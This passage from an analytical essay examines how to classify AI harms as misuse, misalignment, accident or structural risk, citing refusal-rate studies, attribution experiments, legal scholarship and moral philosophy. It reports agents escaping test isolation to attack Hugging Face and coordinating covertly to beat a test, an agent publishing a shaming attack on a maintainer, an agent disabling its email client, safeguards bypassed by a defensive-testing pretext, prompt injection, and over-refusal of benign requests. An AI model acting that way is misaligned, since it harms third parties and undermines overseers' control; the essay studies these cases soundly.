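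A system is statically aligned if its goals match people's current goals, and dynamically aligned if its goals keep matching people's goals as those change. Dynamic alignment makes long, complicated misuse easier because the user can redirect the system at each step. Static alignment makes such misuse harder, but the system becomes misaligned if people's goals change and its own do not.

Whether alignment increases misuse is therefore an empirical question. To answer it, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine the techniques developers use, and they think two kinds plausibly make misuse worse.

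Developers use learning from feedback to make models helpful, honest and harmless. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training moves the model towards the ones they prefer. Constitutional AI works similarly, but the feedback comes from a language model. Training for harmlessness works against misuse, but training for helpfulness and honesty makes the model's assistance to a malicious user better and more accurate. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung judge that a model with too little training in helpfulness and honesty would be much less dangerous, even without any training in harmlessness.

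The other is representation engineering, which changes a model's internal activity to make it, for example, more honest or less inclined to seek power, but can also make it less honest. The method requires access to the model's internals, so at present only designers can use it, unless the weights are public or stolen. Designers are the most straightforward danger in this account, because they have the skill and access to give a model any goals, and might do so by choice or because a government forces them to. The developers of constitutional AI acknowledged in 2022 that their method could make it "easier to train pernicious systems".

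Safety researchers often want an AI system to be corrigible, which means that it lets people correct its goals, but people can also redirect such a system towards harm. An AGI that resisted misuse would avoid this problem, though Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that many people would want an assistant that resists their requests.

In their view, robustness research need not make misuse worse, because it aims to keep a system's behaviour stable when inputs are unusual or hostile, without giving anyone finer control over that behaviour. If it succeeded, it could stop users from using prompts to bypass a system's safeguards. But a perfectly robust system with badly chosen goals would keep those goals too. They also see promise in AI control, a set of methods for keeping a system safe even if it tries to subvert them, but expect these methods to be hard to apply without other drawbacks.

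Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative and do not suggest giving up on alignment. Part of their case is about usefulness more than alignment, since a model that simply knew more chemistry would also help a poisoner more. But they explain why the refusal argument seems right to some people and wrong to others. A chatbot that helps with a fraud is well aligned if the alignment target is the user, but misaligned if the target is a developer who wants refusals. Training for helpfulness and harmlessness pursues both targets at once, and they conflict when a user makes a harmful request.

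Anthropic's recent models give mixed evidence on whether the trade-off exists today. Anthropic ran an automated audit of Claude Opus 5 and several other models, with about 3,200 sessions for each. In each session, one AI model probed the tested model in a simulated scenario, and another scored its behaviour on several dozen dimensions. Opus 5 had better overall alignment scores than three other recent Claude models and cooperated with misuse less than any other model tested. Alignment and resistance to misuse improved together here, but this is partly by definition, because Anthropic lists "knowing cooperation with misuse" among the misalignment-related behaviours it looks for.

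Its successor showed the opposite pattern. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model achieved the best scores so far on the same kind of audit. Yet Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that, in separate tests of agents, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models evaluated. It also helped with benign and dual-use security tasks at the highest rate, as one would expect if helpfulness and refusal trade off. Results from two models cannot show that one rate caused the other, and an overall score can be excellent even if one of its many components is weak.

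### How often agents comply

Researchers have measured how agents respond to harmful requests since at least 2024, when Andriushchenko and colleagues published the AgentHarm benchmark. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite it as evidence that agents were then particularly vulnerable to misuse. The models tested are now several generations old.

Anthropic gave its models malicious tasks to carry out on a computer in a closed test environment, without extra safeguards, according to CoderLegion's *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter* and HackerNoon. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, refused 88.34 per cent of them, about the same as its less capable predecessor, Opus 4.5, which refused 88.39 per cent. Sonnet 4.5 refused 86.08 per cent and Haiku 4.5 refused 77.68 per cent.

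Pilot tests suggested that the kind of task matters too. While operating a graphical interface, Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in a spreadsheet and kept a criminal gang's accounts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet*. Such behaviour was absent or much rarer when the model only exchanged text. Anthropic concluded that its standard alignment training was probably less effective in graphical settings. It also judged that both Opus models had at times "knowingly" helped in small ways, as NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* reports.

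Later models show no steady trend. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused more of the legitimate ones. Opus 5.5 followed in September and had a low refusal rate.

The software around a model can make a larger difference than the choice of model. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) tested agents built on two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5. Without a separate step for reasoning about safety and an explicit option to refuse, neither refused any harmful task. With both additions, each refused more than 90 per cent of harmful tasks and still completed at least 93 per cent of harmless ones. GPT-4o's harm score fell from 0.31 to 0.07.

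A system can fail to carry out a harmful request without refusing it. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna directly on explicitly harmful requests. On average, the model gave a successful harmful answer in 2.7 per cent of cases, but it explicitly refused in only 46 per cent. When the same model ran inside DrugAgent, a scientific agent, refusals fell to 8.7 per cent and harmful successes to 1.3 per cent. The researchers identified refusals by keyword, so a response could fail to help without counting as a refusal. Anthropic's 88 per cent therefore does not imply that the remaining 12 per cent of tasks ended in harm.

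High refusal rates can mislead too. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested chat models, not agents, on prompts about biological research. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97.2 per cent of them, including 91.7 per cent of the benign ones, while DeepSeek R1 refused none. Claude Opus 4.7 would look very safe by its refusal rate alone, but it barely distinguished harmless prompts from harmful ones.

These tests mostly examine a model without the safeguards that a product adds. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the safeguards for Opus 5.5 include rerouting most cybersecurity tasks to an older model and screening a coding agent's actions before it carries them out. Ordinary users should therefore find it harder to get harmful requests carried out than the test results suggest. But determined users can sometimes bypass safeguards, and newer models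 are not always better protected. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol had become easier to manipulate, then adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Independent figures that compare many current agents are still scarce. In December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index that combines five evaluations. The index scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, with more weight on the refusals. It covers only harms that almost everyone condemns. It does not yet cover malicious tool calls, in which an agent uses outside software to do harm, but these are listed for a future version.

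The published rates also weaken the refusal argument on its own terms. A developer that releases a model after measuring an 88 per cent refusal rate does not want the remaining requests to succeed, but it knows that some probably will, even with further safeguards. It could make the model stricter, but the model would then turn away more legitimate work. The developer therefore does not intend any particular fraud but foresees some fraud as a side effect of offering a useful system, and Krueger denied that a known side effect is an accident. "Accident" fits better when compliance surprises the developer, as it apparently did in the spreadsheet cases. Now that Anthropic has published those cases, the word would fit the next one less well.

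## When an agent chooses the means

In the harmful requests discussed so far, the user named the harm. The fraudster asked for help with a fraud, and the pupil asked for the picture. An agent can also cause harm that the user didn't ask for while pursuing a goal the user gave it. Suppose a user tells an agent to make money quickly, and it breaks into bank accounts. He gets the money he wanted, but he never mentioned breaking into accounts, so the system has only partly done what he intended.

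Users can leave more or less to an agent:

- The user sets the goal and the means. He tells the agent to make money by breaking into accounts at a particular bank.
- The user sets only the goal. He tells the agent to make money.
- The agent sets both. The user merely mentions that he is short of money, and the agent starts breaking into accounts.

Ordering the break-in is misuse under all four definitions if the developer objects to it. Asking for money is not misuse under any of them, because the request is not unethical and the user has no harmful aim. Shah and colleagues would call the break-in misalignment if the reason for it lay in the agent or its training. When the agent sets its own goal, the harm is not user-directed, because the user requested nothing. So misuse seems to end where the user stops specifying the means.

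This is too simple, because every instruction leaves some of the means open. A user who names the bank still relies on the agent to find the weak points in its systems. If a user tells an agent to ruin a rival's business and leaves all the means open, the order is still misuse. The classification therefore depends less on how much the agent decided than on whether the harm was part of what the user wanted. The difficult cases are those where the goal is harmless but the user has good reason to expect a harmful method.

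### Whom people see as the cause

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested how people judge such cases. Participants in the UK and the US, recruited through the paid research platform Prolific, each read a fictional report in which a powerful AI system hacks hundreds of accounts at a bank after an exchange with a user named Henry Brown. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how much Brown and the AI each caused the losses, how much each was to blame, and how well each could have foreseen the outcome. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without Brown and without the AI.

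In the first study, 50 participants read that Brown had asked the AI to "generate money quickly" and that the AI had decided by itself to hack the accounts. On average, they rated the AI higher than Brown on causality (80.4 against 42.2), blame (78.4 against 45) and foreseeability (67.9 against 38.1). Intent or foreseeability came up in 26 per cent of their explanations, the AI's autonomy in 20 per cent, and a broken norm in 18 per cent.

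Participants thought the losses would have been less likely without the AI (16.1) than without Brown (38.3), but both ratings were below the middle of the scale. Zwetsloot and Dafoe picture misuse as harm that a different user could have prevented. This harm fits that description, but they had a malicious user in mind, and Brown was not malicious.

The second study compared the three levels of delegation. In every version, Brown wanted money for a political campaign. In the version where the AI set both goal and means, he only told it about his plans, and it inferred that money would increase its own influence. Carro and Lagnado give group sizes of 54, 56 and 52, which add up to 162, but they say they recruited 159 people.

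| What Brown did | Cause: Brown | Cause: AI | Blame: Brown | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hacking | 82 | 62.2 | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| Asked only for money | 50.9 | 79.5 | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| Only mentioned his plans | 48 | 78.1 | 49.4 | 73.2 |

The ratings changed a lot between the version in which Brown ordered the hacking and the one in which he asked only for money. They hardly changed between that second version and one in which he didn't ask for money either, and none of the differences between those two was statistically significant. Participants apparently cared about who chose the hacking and very little about who chose the goal.

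Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI under orders as having little autonomy, and so give more weight to the person who controls it. In an earlier experiment by Cheung and colleagues, one human gave an order and another carried it out, and participants generally saw the second person as the cause.

Two features of the second study's design make it less conclusive than it looks. The report calls Brown "a malicious user" when he orders the hacking but "a user" in the other versions, so the label may have raised his ratings. Brown also asks for a crime whenever he specifies the means and for something harmless whenever he leaves them to the AI, so the study cannot show whether people excuse a user for delegating or only for making a harmless request.

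The third study, with 160 participants, swapped the roles: the AI gave the instructions and Brown hacked the bank. When the AI ordered the hacking, participants still rated Brown as more of a cause than the AI (84.4 against 56.3). When it asked only for money, the difference was much larger (92.7 against 27.4). They rated Brown about the same for obeying an order to hack as for giving one, so his ratings cannot depend only on how close he was to the harm.

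A vague request also counted for more when a human made it to an AI than when an AI made it to a human. Brown scored 50.9 for asking an AI for money, while the AI scored 27.4 for asking him. Carro and Lagnado explain this by saying that an AI may need very little human input to prompt it to act, whereas a person can easily think of such a crime without an AI's help.

The fourth study added the AI's developer. When Brown ordered the hacking, the developer had released the AI to stay ahead of competitors, despite finding in tests that it could suggest ways to attack banks. Causality ratings were 85.7 for Brown, 77.9 for the developer and 54.3 for the AI. When Brown asked only for money, the developer had not done enough security testing, and Brown had gone grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised, although the developer expected users to watch it. The ratings were then about 82 for the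 developer, 73.3 for the AI and 38.1 for Brown. Brown's rating was lower than the 50.9 he received for the same request in the second study, even though he had now been careless too. People seem to see a careless user as less of a cause when the developer was also careless.

In the fifth study, the report described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When Brown asked only for money, his causality rating was 25, about half his rating when the report described a single AI. The ratings came from separate samples, but the difference is large, and Brown made the same request in both cases.

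These are lay judgments about cause and blame in an invented case, and they do not settle who is responsible. If responsibility followed the ratings, a user's share could halve because somebody had described the same product as two components. Participants also gave Brown almost 50 for blame although he had only told an AI about his political plans, and it is hard to say what he had done wrong. Carro and Lagnado present the work as a description of how people think, which they consider relevant to the law because courts often rely on common sense to decide what caused a harm.

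### Three incidents

The experiments did not include a case in which the goal was harmful and an agent did most of the work, but this has happened in practice. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes suspicious activity the company detected in mid-September of that year. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation independently.

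This campaign was misuse, even though the agent did a large share of the work, because the group wanted to break into these organisations and used Claude to do it. The agent's share mainly affects how many people such a group needs.

The group also got past Claude's safeguards by presenting the work as defensive testing for a cybersecurity firm. The request described a legitimate job, but the users meant to use the results for harm, so anyone who classified the case by the wording of the request alone would get it wrong.

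The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, involved no malicious user. OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity tests on several of its models, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. The research institute METR found that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unsanctioned message board to work out how to get past a common hacking test. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

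OpenAI was both developer and user here, as Anthropic had been in its own tests. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) described the unreleased model involved as a research prototype it had never intended to release. It said the models' actions were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks, so the intrusion, like those in Anthropic's tests, was an accident whether judged by the developer's intent or the user's.

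This case fits the three levels of delegation awkwardly. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, so it had specified the general method, but not this target, and it had tried to isolate the agents from outside systems. An order to hack within a closed test is very different from an order to hack a bank, even though the user names the method in both.

The third incident falls between the other two. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, who maintains open-source software, reported that an AI agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. According to Yao's (2026) summary of his account in *Acting with AI*, the agent's operator, who had deployed it, allowed it to find bugs, submit fixes, respond to activity on the code-sharing site GitHub and write blog posts. The operator gave it minimal prompts and did not review the post before it appeared. Shambaugh wrote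 that the agent was trying to damage his reputation and "shame" him into accepting its code (quoted in Krook, 2026, *The AI Criminal Mastermind*).

If this account is right, the agent chose a harmful way to pursue a harmless goal that the operator had set. Unlike the espionage group, the operator had no known wish to hurt anyone. But this operator had deliberately let an agent publish whatever it wrote, whereas OpenAI had at least tried to isolate its agents from the internet. The evidence is weakest on the instructions, because an operator who had asked for the attack would have an obvious reason to deny it.

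*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory study, gives some reason for caution. Twenty researchers interacted for two weeks with agents built on OpenClaw, a framework like the one that Shambaugh's attacker reportedly used. Humans initiated most of what the agents did. The agents usually asked for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously, although software bugs may partly explain this.

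But the study also shows that an agent can choose a drastic means to a harmless end. One agent was trying to keep a piece of information confidential and had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its email client. It did not reliably check whether the information was gone. An agent could therefore plausibly attack a critic after its operator merely told it to blog about its work, but Shambaugh's case doesn't prove that this happened.

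### What a user should foresee

Krook explains that UK criminal law can already treat someone who uses an unwitting person to commit a crime as the perpetrator, and the unwitting person, called an innocent agent, as not guilty. In *Saunders and Archer*, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she handed it to their child, who died. The court convicted him of murder and did not convict her.

An AI agent cannot have criminal intent under current law, so a user who orders it to commit a crime is in a similar position to the husband, however much of the work the agent does. Krook considers the liability of the user, agent, developer and hired helpers in each of a series of scenarios. He finds clear liability in only one of the 20 outcomes, that of the user who intends the crime.

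The innocent-agent rule does not make a user liable for a crime they did not intend. In Krook's example, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people online for the physical work. The user is shocked to find out, and Krook concludes that he is not criminally liable because he did not intend the crime. The people hired would be liable only if they knew what they were part of.

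A user may also intend one crime and have the agent commit another. Krook argues that the user is generally responsible for a larger crime of the same kind if he foresaw it as a possible outcome, but not for an unrelated crime that he neither intended nor foresaw. The foresight test comes from *Chan Wing-siu* (1985). The UK Supreme Court has since held, in *R v Jogee* (2016), that foresight is only evidence of intent and cannot replace it. A burglar whose agent also blackmails the householder might therefore escape liability for the blackmail even if he knew it was possible, unless a jury inferred that he intended it.

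Negligence in civil law requires that the harm was foreseeable, not that anyone intended it. Krook points out that an agent told to send an email will foreseeably write one and send it, so the user might be responsible if the email is defamatory. It is much harder to foresee that an agent asked to make money will start a pyramid scheme. What a user should foresee also depends on what people generally know about agents, so users will probably have to take more care as incidents become public. For example, someone who lets an agent publish blog posts unsupervised after Shambaugh's case has less excuse than the operator in that case had.

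Krook would go further and make users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, so victims would not have to prove fault. He compares an agent to a dangerous animal, whose keeper can be liable under British law if they knew of the danger. The comparison helps only when the agent, or others like it, has misbehaved before.

The criminal lawyer Gabriel Hallevy proposed a similar foresight standard in 2010. Under his natural-probable-consequence model, a user can be liable for an offence he didn't plan if it was a natural and probable consequence of what he did and a reasonable person would have foreseen it. If he planned no crime, he is guilty only if the offence is one that can be committed negligently. If he planned one crime and the AI committed another as a natural and probable consequence, he is liable for both.

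Hallevy's model is stricter than *Jogee* for users who start with a criminal plan. It probably leaves much of Krook's gap open when the user's plan was innocent, because many serious offences require more than negligence.

Yao considers civil liability in the United States, where a California law, AB 316, prevents people who develop, modify or use an AI system from defending themselves simply by pointing out that it acted autonomously. This does not decide how much of the fault is the user's. For that, Yao would have courts examine the log of what the user and the agent did, and classify the particular step that caused the harm instead of the whole incident. A court would ask four questions:

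- Did the user set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of subgoals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step in an ordinary way?
- Was the step within the agent's stated scope and permissions?
- Was it a high-risk step, for example one that was irreversible or affected third parties, and did the agent take it without asking for confirmation?

If the harmful step served the user's goal but the user had not authorised it, Yao compares the user to the client of an independent contractor. A client who specifies the result and leaves the method to the contractor is generally not liable for the method. If the agent pursued a new aim of its own, Yao compares it to an employee who abandons his duties for private purposes. Lawyers call this a frolic, and the employer is not liable for it. Under Yao's scheme, the user would not be liable either.

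It is not always clear which comparison applies. Yao thinks the agent in Shambaugh's case began like a contractor and moved towards a frolic when it produced the attack. But shaming a maintainer is also a way to get code accepted, which was presumably why the operator had the agent submit code. Whether the attack served a new aim or was a nasty means to the old one depends on how a court describes the goal. Logs would not settle every case either. In the espionage campaign, the users presented the work as defensive testing in their instructions, so a log would include that cover story.

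Under the contractor comparison, users also seem to benefit from inattention, because they are not responsible for any method they leave to the agent. Yao partly corrects this. If an agent gives its user a meaningful chance to review its actions and the user knowingly switches it to an autonomous mode, Yao treats the switch as "a user-authorized relaxation of control", which is recorded in the log and can increase the user's share of the fault. But the switch does not authorize everything the agent then does. For example, a user who lets an agent send replies without asking has not permitted it to invent defamatory claims about somebody.

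Yao also discusses Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. Yao argues that a general request for access does not authorise such a commitment, but that a user who had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to make contracts might share the fault. Heyneman's liability would therefore depend on what authority he knew he had given the agent.

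### The reckless operator

One might reply that the agent's choice of means does not affect the basic classification, which depends on whether the operator wants the harm. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) divides harmful agents in this way. Harm is intentional if a malicious operator deploys an agent to cause it, and unintentional if the operator is benign, which the paper defines as not seeking the harmful outcome. In one example, a company tells an agent to stop customers from cancelling. The agent discovers that messages that make people feel guilty reduce cancellations, and escalates to harassment.

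The division between malicious and benign operators fits the clearest incidents well. The espionage group was malicious. OpenAI was benign, and so was the operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh, if the reports are right. But Chocron and colleagues use the division for a limited purpose, which is to trace a harmful agent to the account behind it. They propose placing distinctive text where the agent will read it and asking the model's provider to search its logs for that text. A malicious operator may try to remove the text, so the method must be harder to evade in those cases. They note that their distinction does not determine whether an operator is responsible for the harm.

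Chocron and colleagues also consider only the operator's intent, although somebody else may be directing the agent. They classify the harm as unintentional when an agent reads a hidden instruction on a web page and starts stealing data. The operator did not want this, but whoever planted the instruction presumably did, so the case is also misuse by an outsider. Shapira and colleagues similarly found that agents sometimes obeyed people who were not their owners.

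A reckless operator is harder to classify. Suppose the boiler repairer tells an agent to win customers from his rival by Friday, gives it access to his accounts, and says he does not want to know how it does so. He suspects that it may lie. The agent posts a false claim that the rival has no gas licence, and the rival loses work. The repairer did not seek the lie, so he is a benign operator on Chocron and colleagues' definition. That puts him in the same category as a careful operator whose agent does something nobody could have predicted.

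It may be reasonable to treat the two alike for tracing, since neither is trying to hide when he starts the agent, though the reckless trader has a reason to hide once his rival complains. It is not reasonable to treat them alike when deciding whether the reckless trader misused AI. Probably only Zwetsloot and Dafoe's ethical standard would count him as a misuser, as when he repeated pub gossip. "Accident" fits better than it did then, because this time the agent did something he had not asked for. But the word leaves out his decision to let an agent use his accounts and ignore what it might do with them.

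An operator's state of mind can also change while an agent is running. The trader was reckless when the agent first posted the false claim. If he then reads the claim, knows it is false, and lets the agent keep posting it, the later posts are close to deliberate, even if he never gives another instruction. Yao's proposal to classify each harmful step separately is useful here because a single label for the whole episode would ignore either the trader's initial recklessness or his later knowledge.

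Something similar may apply to the Hugging Face intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June. Responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. Letting the agents continue may have been reckless or negligent, depending on whether the staff recognised a risk to outsiders. The alert alone does not establish either, because activity inside a test network might not have suggested an attack on another company. OpenAI never wanted the intrusion, so its intent was the same before and after the alert, but after 27 June its staff had a warning and a chance to stop the agents.

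## When the harm is spread over many users or many victims

Most of the cases so far have had one user or operator whose decisions an investigator could examine. But harm can also come from many users who each contribute so little that nobody would notice if one of them stopped, or from one user who harms many victims slightly. These situations are easy to confuse, but only harm from many users blurs the line between misuse and structural risk. A single user could have prevented all of the harm by behaving differently, however many victims there were.

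Shah and colleagues classify a risk as structural only if the harm arises from interaction between several parties and could not be prevented just by changing "one person's behaviour, one system's alignment, or one system's safety controls".

### Twenty million fake reviews

Suppose 20 million fake restaurant reviews, all written with AI, are posted on one website. One user could have posted all of them, or a million users could have posted 20 each. The total is the same in both cases, and we can assume the harm to diners and honest restaurants is too.

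| Who posts the reviews | What changes | Fake reviews left |
|---|---|---|
| One user | He stops | None |
| A million users | One of them stops | 19,999,980 |
| A million users, all with the same AI system | The system refuses to write fake reviews | None, unless users find another system |
| A million users, divided equally among ten AI systems | One system refuses | 18 million, or up to 20 million if its users switch |

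Harm caused by a single user is not structural, because that user could have prevented all of it, whereas stopping one of a million users reduces the total harm by only a millionth.

The classification also depends on the market for AI systems. If all the users rely on one chatbot, its developer could prevent the harm by changing the chatbot's safety controls, so the harm isn't structural even though no single user makes a difference. If the users behave the same way but are spread across ten chatbots, the harm is structural. This is reasonable for finding out who could prevent the harm, which is why Shah and colleagues group risks as they do. It is less helpful for finding out what the users did wrong.

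Taken literally, the test also counts too many harms as structural. If two fraudsters post ten million reviews each, neither could have prevented the harm alone, because the other's ten million would remain. Few people would call two fraudsters a structural problem. The test makes more sense as a matter of degree, so that with *n* equally active users, stopping one removes 1/*n* of the harm. But then the harm doesn't become structural at any particular number of users.

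When small harms add up, action against individual users can be worthwhile even if no single user matters. Stopping 90 per cent of the people who post fake reviews, for example, removes 18 million reviews. The avalanche that writers on structural risk use as a comparison is different. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* explains that any of many hikers might set off an avalanche, so preventing it means stopping all of them. Stopping 90 per cent of the hikers might therefore achieve nothing.

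To count as structural, a harm has to arise from interaction. If a million people each decide independently to post fake reviews, they are not interacting much, and one could describe the result as a million small misuses. But if restaurant owners post fake reviews because their competitors do, an owner who stops would lose customers while the others carried on. That competitive pressure is a much stronger reason to call the harm structural than the number of users alone.

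Each of the million users misuses AI if he would be misusing it as the only user. None of the four definitions of misuse mentions how many other people do the same thing. An owner who posts 20 invented reviews means to mislead diners, since the reviews only work if people believe them. He may not want to hurt anyone, so the stricter definitions leave some doubt about whether this is misuse, but the same doubt would exist if nobody else had ever posted a fake review. The harm can therefore be misuse by each user and structural overall. The number of users could excuse him only if his own share of the harm were too small to count.

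### Bob and the business AI

*Misalignment and misuse* (Grace, 2020) describes a man, Bob, who deceives nobody, unlike the fake reviewers. Bob is deciding whether to get an AI system that plans strategy for his business, which will thrive with the system and struggle without it. He suspects that if this sort of thing continues, AI systems will control everything within several hundred years. Grace thinks he probably wouldn't hesitate to get it, just as businesses use petrol vehicles even when the people involved believe that climate change will be a catastrophe in hundreds of years.

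Many companies get such systems, which gradually accumulate resources and influence. The systems' only goal is for certain businesses to succeed in name. They eventually put all the resources in the universe into many thriving 21st-century businesses, leaving the future worthless.

Grace defines her categories by who wanted the bad outcome. In misuse, the people involved wanted it. In misalignment, the AI wanted it and its human creators did not. In an accident, nobody in power wanted it, but an error caused it. She argues that Bob's case combines all three, because the outcome required both a misuser and a misaligned AI, and other people, perhaps those who built the technology or wrote the laws, may have left the decision to Bob by accident.

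It is doubtful whether Bob is a misuser by Grace's own definition, because he doesn't seem to want the outcome. She argues that he liked it more than a long and glorious human future in which his business did less well. But someone can prefer an option without wanting everything that comes with it, just as a traveller who books a cheap dawn flight does not want to get up at four. Bob wants his business to thrive and accepts the rest, which is oblique intent if he is practically certain of the result and recklessness if he only suspects it. Grace's description allows either, since she writes that Bob "suspects" the outcome when he decides, and later asks the reader to suppose that people like him chose it knowingly.

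Bob also never had the choice that Grace attributes to him. If he turns the system down, other companies will still use theirs, and the future will almost certainly be just as bad. He is choosing between a thriving business and a struggling one, so his decision doesn't show that he would sacrifice humanity's future for his business. Grace writes that the outcome happened because "people like Bob" chose it. Business owners as a group did choose between two futures, but it doesn't follow that Bob did.

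The claim that the AI is misaligned is more convincing. For a long time the systems do roughly what their buyers wanted, but Grace specifies that they care only about nominal success. Bob didn't intend that, and presumably the makers didn't either. The makers would surely object to a universe full of successful but pointless businesses.

Grace's claim about an accident is the least certain, since she says only that it "may well" be one. The makers and legislators might know as much as Bob does. If legislators allowed the systems because they feared that other countries would get ahead, they accepted a known risk for a benefit, as Bob did, and did not make an error in Grace's sense. That would be better described as structural risk, which is not among her categories. Bob's case also passes the test in Shah and colleagues if the companies use systems from several makers, because correcting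 one system would then not be enough.

These doubts do not undermine Grace's main point that outcomes result from the interaction of many choices and need not reflect any one party's values. Two of her labels fit less well than she suggests, but no single label fits better. Whether Bob misuses AI depends on the definition of misuse. He does not intend harm, so he falls outside the definitions that require intent. Under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition, he misuses AI if getting the system was unethical, though he could reply that getting it made no difference.

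### Contributions too small to notice

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, argues that this reply is often no excuse. In his example, each of a thousand torturers used to turn a switch a thousand times on his own victim. No single turn made a perceptible difference, but together they caused severe pain. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once for every victim. The victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit calls them the Harmless Torturers and claims that each acts just as wrongly as he used to.

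Parfit offers two explanations of why each torturer acts wrongly. If pain can get worse without the sufferer noticing, each torturer adds a tiny amount to the pain of a thousand people, which is a large total. If pain can't get worse unnoticed, no torturer harms anyone by himself, but each still acts wrongly because of what they do together. The second explanation requires that the torturers would cause suffering if enough of them acted, that they would cause the most suffering if all of them did, and that each knows this and believes enough of them will act.

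The knowledge requirement matters for AI users. A restaurant owner who knows that fake reviews are ruining the website, and expects other owners to keep posting them, is in a similar position to the torturers. An owner who thinks he is the only cheat isn't in that position, although he may still be acting wrongly because he is lying. Bob only suspects what the other companies' choices will lead to, so it is unclear whether he knows enough.

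Bob is more like the fishermen in another of Parfit's examples. Many fishermen share a lake, and each can catch more in the next few seasons if he does not restrict his catch, but this lowers the total catch by much more. The loss to each of the others is trivial, and the fishermen believe that trivial effects do not matter morally, so none of them does anything he believes to be wrong. After a few seasons they cannot feed their children. Unlike the torturers, they never wanted anybody to suffer. They have a selfish reason to agree on limits, because they will go hungry too. Bob lacks even this reason, because he will be dead long before the AI systems take over.

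The torturers' case raises an objection to the second explanation. If one torturer stayed at home, no victim would notice. If pain can't become imperceptibly better, the victims would then suffer just as much as when all the torturers came to work. It would be false that the torturers cause the most suffering when they all act, so Parfit's principle wouldn't condemn them. Parfit replies that the principle needs a complicated qualification, which he leaves out. He believed that pain can become imperceptibly worse, so he didn't need the principle to condemn the torturers, but he gives no full answer to readers who disagree with him about pain.

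McMahan (2021), in *Defence Against Parfit’s Torturers*, raises a different objection, to the explanation that adds up tiny pains. He assumes that each shock is just barely perceptible and imagines a thousand people, the Inflictors, who each give one such shock to each of a thousand victims of their own. A million people feel a slight pain for eight hours, and nobody is in agony. Each Inflictor causes the same total amount of pain as each Harmless Torturer, but McMahan thinks that what she does is much less seriously wrong, and that this would be hard to deny even if she had five thousand victims. The total therefore cannot be the whole explanation. He thinks the Harmless Torturers act worse because each of them contributes to the agony of particular people.

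McMahan also doubts that it matters whether people act as a group. Suppose a thousand people are about to suffer 999 insect bites each, and somebody who knows this also gives each of them one shock. McMahan thinks this person acts just as wrongly as a Harmless Torturer, despite having no accomplices. Parfit moved towards this view in a later printing of his book, where he asked how it could matter whether someone produces bad effects jointly with other agents or with nature.

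If McMahan is right, the effect of the fake reviews on each restaurant matters more than their total number. If all 20 million target the same thousand restaurants, each restaurant receives 20,000 bad reviews and might well close. If they are spread over 20 million businesses, each receives one. A user who posts 20 reviews does something considerably worse in the first case if he knows about the other reviews his victims are receiving. He could not excuse himself by pointing out that he had never been in contact with the other users.

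McMahan's torturers add to their victims' pain intentionally, so his argument is easier to apply to malicious reviewers than to Bob. Parfit's principle requires knowledge of the harm but not a wish to cause it, so it could cover Bob if he were sure enough of the outcome. Even if Parfit's argument succeeds, it shows only that Bob acts wrongly, which would make him a misuser by an ethical standard but not under definitions that require intent to harm.

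We can blame each contributor without having to deal with them one at a time. Parfit distinguishes political solutions, such as taxes and penalties, which change people's situation, from moral ones, which change the people. He thought moral solutions were often better, partly because nobody has to enforce them, but that political solutions were often easier to bring about, because "situations can be changed more easily than people." Someone can therefore believe that every fake reviewer misuses AI and still think the best remedy is to change how the website ranks restaurants.

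### One user and many victims

Parfit also discusses a commuter who drives to work instead of taking the bus. He saves some time, but he might delay a hundred other people by 20 seconds each, or a thousand people by two seconds each. Either way, they lose 2,000 seconds in total, more than half an hour, and none of them has much reason to complain.

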